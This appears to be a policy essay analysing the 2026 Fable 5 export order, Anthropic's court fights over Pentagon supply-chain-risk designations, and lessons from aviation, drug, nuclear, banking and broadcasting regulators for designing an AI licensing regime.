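Lutnick's order had no published test and no end date, and Anthropic had to apply for licences to the same department that had imposed the requirement. Ball contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse a drug only on grounds set by Congress, must explain the refusal in writing, and faces appeals up to the courts. The events of 2026 are therefore poor evidence about a statute written to control model releases, because they can't show whether the same officials would have obeyed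 rules like the FDA's.

The order applied to only some of Fable 5's users, but all of them lost access to the model, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Senior technical staff went to Washington to negotiate. Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to a company that was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $965 billion. That seems too strong for a nineteen-day order, since Anthropic could still sell all its other models, but it might have been accurate if the ban had lasted a year.

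The government's largest gain was leverage. After using export controls once, it could influence a rival's launch with a request. A former Trump administration official told Fox Business that if a company is slow to deal with problems, the president will force it to make changes. According to people close to Anthropic, officials in June wanted the company to withdraw a model before they had given it any details of the threat. A developer that honestly disagrees about the danger could therefore face the same treatment as a careless one.

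The public record shows the government using this leverage to influence who gets a model, when they get it and what safeguards it has. There is no public evidence that it used the leverage to win its older dispute with Anthropic. The company was still fighting the supply-chain designation in court when Fable 5 came back in July.

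## How courts have confined regulators to their subject

A California court ruled on Anthropic's older dispute with the Pentagon on 27 August 2026, and a Washington appeals court ruled on it on 25 September. Both had to decide how far a limited power over an AI supplier extends, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Two restrictions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms that let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.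 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. He was therefore ready to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain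 risk under two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California held that this language refers to covert acts and hacks. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms, however stubbornly, is not an adversary.

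The Pentagon had also changed its reasons. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but dropped that claim once Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model after the Pentagon installs it. The remaining fear was that Anthropic might poison a future version, a risk that many other software suppliers also pose. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered gentler measures. Its risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than the intelligence official named in the regulations. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

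Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and due process by acting without notice. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this section, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*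 (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions".

| Point | Section 3252, California | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
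| Who must pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Last verb in the list | Subvert | Manipulate |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon showed no sign of considering any | The secretary could choose a clean break |
| A chance to respond first | Necessary, since nothing was urgent | Unnecessary, since the secretary had to act quickly |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |

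According to the National Law Review, the majority thought that a less intrusive measure, cancelling the contract for the same stated reasons, would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also accepted that checking each military use of Claude would be slow and uncertain. It agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the designation, because the Pentagon had tolerated it for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published its views.

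Lin drew the opposite inference from the same negotiations. If officials really feared sabotage, they would hardly have kept trying to sign a contract, so she thought they wanted to punish the company in public and then make a deal in private. The courts disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the order to other companies to cut their ties. A quarrel over one contract term doesn't explain those measures well, though it explains the narrower designation reviewed in Washington much better.

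### What one verb changed

Suppose the Pentagon buys an older model from Merrow. Under section 3252, the Pentagon would need some reason to think that Merrow might secretly sabotage the model. Under section 4713, as the majority reads it, Merrow manipulates the model by training it to refuse something the Pentagon wants. If Merrow trained a model to refuse questions about pathogens so that it would pass the biology test, the change could satisfy one agency and count as manipulation to another.

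The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security and rule out gentler measures, but the majority gave him wide discretion on both. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or can send out updates. So Dwarkesh Patel's worry about elastic words was justified here. The statute has a definition, but it ends in a broad verb.

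Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Her reading fits a list that starts with sabotage better than the majority's does, and the majority's brings nearly every software supplier within the definition. The majority still has a reasonable argument from the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "adversary". Henderson wrote only about the statute, so her dissent doesn't support Lin's finding of retaliation.

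On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. In California, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* found no further action after she made the order permanent.

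Anthropic's win in California doesn't cancel the other designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once. Contractors may not use Claude in performing a military contract, and lawyers aren't certain whether that includes, for example, a contractor's payroll software. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which would extend the order's effect beyond what it formally covers.

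### Buying is different from licensing

Both statutes give the government power as a customer. Neither would have let Hegseth stop Anthropic from selling Claude to a hospital, so the litigation is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a release control.

Developers probably have more protection when the government regulates them than when it is their customer. Courts give the government extra freedom to choose its own suppliers and staff, much as they would a private employer. Lin held that this freedom didn't apply to the measures against Anthropic, because a ban covering all agencies and other companies' private dealings went far beyond ending a contract. A release control doesn't involve choosing suppliers, so a developer that alleged retaliation could expect the stricter test that Lin used. But judges may also defer to officials on national security when the government is regulating,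 and the Washington majority relied heavily on that kind of deference.

### Staying within the statute

An agency has only the powers that a legislature gives it. The Food and Drug Administration had treated nicotine as a drug and issued rules restricting the marketing of cigarettes to children. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that smoking was a grave danger to health, but held by five votes to four that Congress hadn't given the agency power over tobacco. Congress gave it that power in 2009.

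This rule applies to a model licence. If Merrow's next model passes the biology test but can break into banks, the agency can't block it. But this protection depends on the statute's wording. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. The majority in Anthropic's case interpreted the statute itself and still found a broad power. If a published test determined when the agency could act, judges would have less to interpret.

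### Conditions on a permit

The Supreme Court's most developed rules about conditions come from disputes over land. In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a couple build a bigger beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their beachfront. The state said the house would spoil the view of the sea from the road, but public access to the beachfront would not improve that view. The Court held that a condition must serve the purpose for which the state requires the permit.

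In *Dolan* (1994) the Supreme Court added that the condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm. A city in Oregon wanted part of a shop owner's land for a bicycle path because her larger shop would bring more traffic. The path was relevant, but the city hadn't shown that it would offset the extra traffic. *Koontz* (2013) extended both requirements to demands for money and to permits denied because the owner refused the condition.

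If these rules governed model licences, the agency could probably require Merrow to spend $2 million on screening users who ask about viruses. It couldn't make Merrow pay for a football stadium, which has nothing to do with pathogens. A demand for $500 million towards a public vaccine laboratory would meet the first requirement but probably fail the second, unless the agency could show that Merrow's model created a danger on that scale.

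These rules apply to model licences only by extension, because the Court developed them for land, under the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. Its approach to dangerous products has been looser. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it let the government require a company to disclose valuable safety data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, as long as the company knew the terms and they were rationally related to a legitimate interest. In 2015 the Court refused to apply this reasoning to farmers who had to give the government part of their raisin crop, and Chief Justice John Roberts noted that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A model that failed a biological-weapons test looks more like a dangerous pesticide, so the looser approach might apply to it. Merrow would be much safer if the licensing statute itself required every condition to be germane and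 proportionate.

### Funding and pressure through others

The government can also attach conditions to its funding. In *Agency for International Development v. AOSI* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its programme pays for, but the Court held that it can't use the money to control what a group says outside the programme.

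If a state gave Merrow a grant for vaccine research, it could insist that Merrow spend the money on vaccines, but it couldn't demand an end to the newspaper columns. The case clearly applies to such a grant, but it covers a model licence only by extension, through a broader principle that the state may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. The extension hardly matters for the columns, because they are political speech and the First Amendment already forbids an official to retaliate against them by delaying a retest.

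Merrow's ban on mass surveillance has weaker protection than the columns. Merrow can argue for the ban in public, but that doesn't give it a right to a government contract on its own terms. The Washington majority relied on this distinction when it found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy. An official who wants different terms of use can therefore avoid a speech claim by objecting only to the terms.

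Officials sometimes pressure a company's business partners instead of the company itself. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A regulator may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten those others with regulatory action in order to punish the group's speech.

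This rule applies to Merrow directly, with or without a licensing law. An official could not use the threat of inspections to make the hospital chain cancel its contract with a company whose chief executive attacks the government. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that its dispute with Anthropic was only about business. But the rule doesn't guarantee a remedy. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA couldn't recover damages from Vullo, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

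### Could a model be speech?

A release control is much harder to defend if the model is protected speech. American courts have not settled whether models are, and the answer may differ between a model's weights and the text it produces.

Computer code is the closest comparison to model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that required a licence before he could post encryption programs online. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. The reasoning in *Junger* applies poorly to weights because nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn what somebody thinks, although researchers do study them.

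Outputs look more like ordinary speech, but it isn't obvious whose speech they are. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The users' right may be the better argument for Merrow, since doctors and students have an interest in reading what the model writes about medicine.

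| If a court treats the model as | What the agency would have to show | Likely result for the biology block |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary product | A rational reason for the rule | The block stands |
| Speech, with a rule aimed at its function | An important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no much greater burden than necessary | The block probably stands, but Merrow could ask to release a version without the virology |
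| Fully protected speech | A justification strong enough to overcome a heavy presumption against prior approval | The block is in serious trouble unless the danger is grave and well proven |

The last row would also change the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and could hold up a film only briefly in the meantime. Under those rules, Merrow's agency would have to sue within days or allow the model's release, much like the option in Anthropic's framework that requires the agency to sue first.

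Even full First Amendment protection might not prevent the government from restricting a model that helps people make weapons. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The episode suggests that judges will allow prior restraint when the danger seems grave enough, but that it achieves little once the information is out.

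A biology test probably belongs in the middle row, because it measures what a model enables a user to do, not the opinions it expresses. A rule against models that criticise tariffs would target ideas and should face the strictest review if outputs count as speech at all. If they are not speech, courts would have much weaker grounds for limiting political testing, so Merrow has a lot to lose from a ruling that a model is just a product.

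### Why a good case may not be enough

Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. The judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation, and the case took 200 days even on a fast schedule. At $20 million a day, a 200-day wait would cost Merrow $4 billion. The Fable 5 order ended after 19 days without any ruling.

Judges refused to suspend the designation after weighing the company's losses against the national security risk of interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them describing the harm as "relatively contained" and limited to "a single private company". Almost any release control could present courts with the same choice, since one company would usually be losing money and officials would be warning of a disaster. Judges are right to be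 careful about a danger they can't assess, but that caution can also help an official with a weak case.

Secrecy makes the danger even harder to assess. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that section 3252 rules out judicial review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. In Anthropic's case, the government filed the whole record in public, so Lin could see that the entire justification was a four-page memo. Even so, Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the formal section 4713 determination 16 days after its date. If the benchmark were classified, like the one in the June order, Merrow would have even less information with which to challenge a decision. Courts can sometimes decide without secret evidence. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's owner to sell it or face a ban, and said it had not relied on the government's classified evidence.

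A company must also be willing to sue. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it, so no judge has had to consider what the government could have done if OpenAI had refused. American law firms faced a similar choice in 2025, when President Trump issued or threatened orders against firms he disliked. The four that sued all won in the trial courts, but nine others made deals that promised about $940 million in free legal work. Most of these firms settled even though they had many litigators. Merrow's strongest legal claim would be over the newspaper columns, but the columns are also the easiest thing for it to give up, so the claim would probably never reach a judge.

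## What happened in aviation, medicine, banking and broadcasting

When a company decides not to sue its regulator, its protection depends on how the regulator behaves. Both sides in the debate over AI cite older industries, which have had regulators for decades.

In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, described the regulator that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state Departments of Motor Vehicles where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the rules would handicap America against China, which would not adopt them. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Most people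 support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and America won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material.

Kahn is right that safety rules needn't ruin an industry, but new drugs are a closer comparison than restaurants for judging delay. A restaurant can serve new dishes without approval, whereas Merrow would need approval for every new model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily takes about ten months to review a new drug. If Merrow finished a model every four months and each one waited ten months for approval, it would usually have two or three models waiting.

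A thriving industry may also do what officials ask on unrelated subjects. Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world when it agreed in 2025 to give the US government a share of its sales to China. The DMV is a fairly reassuring model for limiting unrelated demands, because the driving test has published criteria and an examiner can't easily fail someone for an unrelated reason, such as a bumper sticker. Even so, examiners in Illinois took bribes for truck licences during the 1990s, and some of the money went to the campaign fund of the official in charge.

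### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar planes the next day. On 24 January the FAA (2024) told Boeing it would not allow any increase in MAX production until it was satisfied that Boeing had fixed its quality problems. The FAA could insist on this because Boeing needs an FAA certificate to manufacture airliners, and each new MAX needs its own certificate before it can fly.

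According to the trade journal AJOT, the limit was 38 planes a month, the pace at which Boeing had been trying to stabilise production before the accident. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025 after inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 Boeing passed another review and began moving to 47 (The Spokesman-Review, *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*).

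The limit probably cut output less than these figures suggest. Boeing delivered 265 planes of the 737 family in 2024, or about 22 a month, because it slowed its own lines to fix faults and its machinists went on strike for seven weeks. It reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025. By late 2026 the FAA's limit was no longer the main obstacle. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) quotes Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, as saying in October that the company was taking longer than expected to perform well at 47 a month. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in November, in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, that a new production line also needed an FAA audit before it could deliver planes.

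The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) describes a six-week audit and a demand for an improvement plan within 90 days, covering training, suppliers, work instructions and the way employees report safety problems. Senior FAA officials met Boeing every week, and the agency's head wanted "a fundamental cultural shift". These demands affected much of the factory, but all of them related to whether planes leave it correctly assembled. Boeing also replaced most of its top leadership after the accident, but the FAA's published list of actions contains no order to dismiss anyone, and airlines had also been demanding changes.

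The FAA mostly kept to aircraft safety, even though its standard, "until we are satisfied", is as open-ended as the review that frightened Merrow. One likely reason is that its inspectors spend their careers looking at aircraft and can point to a specific fault. Another may be that the agency trusted Boeing too much to try to run the company. Before two MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

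### Drugs and reactors

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA finds it safe and effective for a stated use. Once the drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for other uses. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs in American doctors' offices were for uses the FDA had not approved.

The boundary has lasted partly because states license doctors and partly because doctors defend it. Three doctors sued the FDA over posts that told people not to take ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, for Covid. In 2023 an appeals court let the case proceed and wrote that the agency may inform the public but not give medical advice. The FDA later agreed to remove the posts. Congress has moved the boundary a little by allowing a clearly germane condition. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require special training or certification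 for doctors who prescribe especially dangerous drugs, such as thalidomide, which causes birth defects.

A newer FDA programme is harder to defend as narrow. In 2025 the agency began offering vouchers that promised a review in one or two months for drugs that served national priorities, and it later counted affordability among them. On 6 November Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed with the White House to cut the prices of weight-loss drugs, and the FDA announced a voucher for each company the same day. Congress has never given the FDA power over prices. Cheaper drugs may well be a good thing, but the vouchers let officials offer faster reviews in return for them, whereas the ordinary approval process gave officials much less to bargain with.

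The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They usually work at a site for several years and can enter the control room, read records and attend meetings. They can't tell the operators how to run the reactor, but they report what they find, and the commission grades problems by colour from green to red. Worse grades lead to more inspections, and the commission can order a shutdown. Most inspection reports are public. The company can't send the inspectors away, whereas Anthropic could send away its embedded evaluators.

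A regulator may stay narrow because it is too timid. In November 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year. The commission instead let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and that less than a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the coolant. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission's wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

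### How a bank loses its freedom in steps

American bank law has the clearest example of control that increases with danger. Congress created prompt corrective action in 1991, after failed savings institutions cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. The amount of control depends on a bank's capital, which is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank paid all its debts. The leverage ratio is that capital divided by the bank's total assets.

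The table shows an invented bank as its loans go bad. The thresholds come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Three other ratios, which adjust for how risky the bank's assets are, can also move a bank into a lower category.

| Category | Leverage ratio | The invented bank | What changes |
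|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | $600 million of capital, $10 billion of assets (6%) | It may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | $450 million, $9.85 billion (4.6%) | It faces limits on deposits that it gets through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | $350 million, $9.75 billion (3.6%) | It stops dividends, submits a recovery plan, and faces limits on growth and acquisitions |
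| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | $250 million, $9.65 billion (2.6%) | The regulator can make it sell shares, shrink, elect a new board or dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | $180 million, $9.58 billion (1.9%) | The regulator must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

General control begins only in the last row, where a conservator runs the bank or a receiver sells it or winds it up. This is because who stands to lose depends on how much capital is left. If the bank has $600 million of capital and a bet loses $300 million, the owners bear the whole loss. If it has $50 million, the owners lose $50 million on the same bet, and others, mostly the insurance fund, lose the remaining $250 million. The owners therefore have more reason to gamble as their capital runs out, and the state has more reason to stop them.

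The law gives regulators some discretion but limits it. After notice and a chance for a hearing, they can treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices, but they can't put it into the last category this way, because that depends on its capital levels. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* also requires written determinations. A dismissed manager can get a hearing within 30 days, but has to prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank. To guard against lenient regulators, the statute also normally requires an inspector general to investigate and report on the supervision of a bank if its failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million.

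The system still isn't especially good at preventing losses. Officials can't easily bend a bank's capital figures, but those figures may change too late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital since 2008 and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Silicon Valley Bank was still well capitalised on paper when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day under other powers.

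### Reputation risk

Bank supervisors may act against practices that endanger a bank. In the 1990s they began to examine "reputation risk", roughly the danger that bad publicity would hurt a bank. Almost any unpopular customer can bring bad publicity, so supervisors now had a reason to look at whom a bank served. In 2011 the FDIC published a list of merchants it associated with high risk, which included both Ponzi schemes and sellers of guns and ammunition. It withdrew the list in 2014 after complaints that banks were closing the accounts of lawful businesses.

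Supervisors can also discourage a bank without forbidding anything. In February 2025 the FDIC released documents about banks that wanted to offer cryptocurrency-related services. It had earlier released 25 letters in which it asked 24 institutions to pause such plans. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that banks had also faced repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that the vast majority "simply stopped trying". Hill was a longstanding critic of this policy, and supervisors had real financial reasons to worry about cryptocurrency. The letters are therefore better evidence of how delay discourages banks than of the effect of reputation risk alone.

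The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining reputation risk in March 2025. The Federal Reserve followed in June, and its *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks* (2026) proposed making the change a formal rule. The OCC and the FDIC adopted their own rules in April 2026. They wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that they did so because nobody could measure reputation risk reliably and because it let supervisors' personal views influence their decisions. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for its main financial ratings.

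That finding is good evidence against the old practice, but it depends partly on the rule's definition. The definition excludes bad publicity that is clearly and directly about a bank's financial condition, which is the kind most likely to start a run. Some commenters on the proposal also objected that the agencies hadn't shown that supervisors had caused banks to drop customers. The agencies replied that the potential for misuse was enough.

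Regulators then used their leverage over banks' choice of customers in the opposite direction. The OCC's *Licensing and Community Reinvestment Act* (2025) announced that the agency would consider whether a bank had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning refusing or restricting services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. The OCC considers this record when a bank applies to open a branch, merge or change its senior managers. In October 2026 it reported on the nine largest national banks after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026) notes that the report did not find any particular conduct unlawful. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026) confirms that the OCC will nevertheless keep considering such conduct when it reviews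 banks' applications.

Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives in the OCC's report and thought reputation risk was real. A bank that hopes to merge now has a reason to keep a coal company's account, though it might once have had a reason to close it. One account is usually worth much less to a bank than its regulator's approval. Supervisors' criticisms are normally confidential, so the customer may never learn why the bank changed its decision.

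### Three bargains in 2025

A merger that transfers broadcasting or telecoms licences needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which considers whether the transfer serves the "public interest". In 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, told companies to end their diversity programmes if they wanted approval. Verizon promised to end its own in a letter on 15 May, and the next day the FCC approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of the network company Frontier.

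The film company Skydance needed the FCC's approval to take over Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. In early July, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which President Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Skydance then promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to receive complaints about bias at CBS. The FCC approved the $8 billion deal on 24 July by two votes to one. Carr denied that the lawsuit had affected the review. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, accused the agency of using its power to pressure Paramount.

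The FCC has rules against discrimination in broadcasters' hiring, so the promises about diversity had some connection to its work. The promise about news coverage is more troubling, because the law that gives the FCC its power also forbids it to censor broadcasters. But merging companies rarely wait for a judge to rule, because delay can end a deal. In 2023, under President Biden, the FCC sent the sale of the television company Tegna to a hearing instead of ruling on it, and the deal collapsed when the buyer's financing expired.

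US Steel's case began as a review of foreign ownership. The president can block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and courts generally can't review his judgement of the threat. Biden blocked Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase of the company in January 2025. Trump allowed it in June in return for a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over decisions including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad, closing some plants early and cutting promised investment. Nippon Steel faced a $565 million fee if the deal failed, and the contract was due to expire on 18 June, the day the sale closed.

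In September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to The Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the company that the president would use his veto, and the company kept the work going. The government's power to check foreign buyers had given it a lasting say in how a steelmaker runs its plants. An American owner could have stopped the work without asking, although the government could argue that a country at war needs steel.

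In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already weakened the chip to satisfy earlier export limits. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD struck a bargain with the government, agreeing to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if political obstacles eased, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million.

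The payment did nothing for the stated purpose of the licence, since any help the chips might give the Chinese army would be the same after Nvidia had paid. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the export control statute bans fees for licence applications, but Nvidia had little reason to sue over terms that let it sell. In December Trump announced a similar arrangement for a stronger chip, the H200, with a 25% share for the government. The next month the government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States to foreign buyers, which was probably easier to defend in court than an export fee.

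### What separates the cases

| Power | Can outsiders check the trigger? | Are the reasons public? | Who mainly decides? | Is there a useful appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's limit | Partly, through specific faults | In outline | Inspectors and the agency's head | Boeing didn't test it |
| Ordinary drug approval | Largely, through clinical trials | Mostly | Career scientists | Yes, but slow |
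| Reactor inspection | Largely, through graded findings | Mostly | Career inspectors | Yes |
| Prompt corrective action | Yes, through capital ratios | In writing to the bank | Career supervisors | For some orders |
| Reputation risk | No | Rarely | Career supervisors | Hardly |
| FCC mergers | No | Yes, but after the bargaining | Political appointees | Rarely before the deal expires |
| US Steel's golden share | No | Only in part | The president | Hardly |
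| Nvidia's revenue share | No | Hardly | The president | Not one that Nvidia wanted |

The groups differ most clearly in whether outsiders could check the trigger. The FAA's standard was loose, but Boeing's faults were physical and inspectors could describe them. Officials applying a "public interest" or "national security" standard had much more freedom to decide what would meet it.

Professional staff help less than one might hope, since career bank supervisors applied reputation risk for decades. Repeated dealings between a regulator and a company don't explain much either. The FAA has to work with Boeing for years, which gives both sides a reason to behave. But Verizon and Nvidia also expect to need their regulators again, and that gave them a reason to agree. Published reasons are useful only if they explain what the company gave up. The FCC published its approval of the Paramount deal,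 and people still disagree about what Paramount gave up to get it.

The most dangerous kind of permission seems to be a one-off decision with no clear standard, made when the company urgently needs an answer. Nippon Steel had a contract about to expire, and Skydance had already waited about a year to close its deal. The FDA's vouchers also fit this pattern, because a company can ask for an ordinary review under settled rules but has no right to a fast one. The leverage calculation for Merrow gave the same result for delay, but these cases show that an official can also offer a faster decision in exchange for concessions.

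These cases were chosen because they are well known and illustrate different outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often regulatory powers spread. Quiet favours also leave fewer records than production limits do, so some powers that look narrow may have a worse history than published accounts show.

Three of the four powers that spread did so in 2025 under one president, so the officials may matter more than the statutes. But the FAA raised Boeing's limit after an ordinary inspection under the same president, and reputation risk and the Tegna hearing date from earlier administrations. Even if the design of a power doesn't determine who will try to misuse it, it probably affects how easily a determined official can.

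### How AI differs

The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, so a bank that suspects unfair treatment can compare itself with many others. An AI regulator would oversee about five frontier developers, so each would have few others to compare itself with. The FAA's regulation of Boeing shows that a regulator's power can stay narrow even when a company has no domestic rival of its kind. But the lack of a rival also made it hard for the FAA to be tough on Boeing, because airlines had few other places to buy planes.

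AI also changes much faster. The FAA (2026) certified the smallest version of the MAX in August after almost a decade of review. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a delay that an aircraft maker could survive might use up most of a model's commercial life. Sacks's warning about queues applies most strongly here. Kahn's examples don't answer it, though a short deadline like the one in Merrow's five-day retest might.

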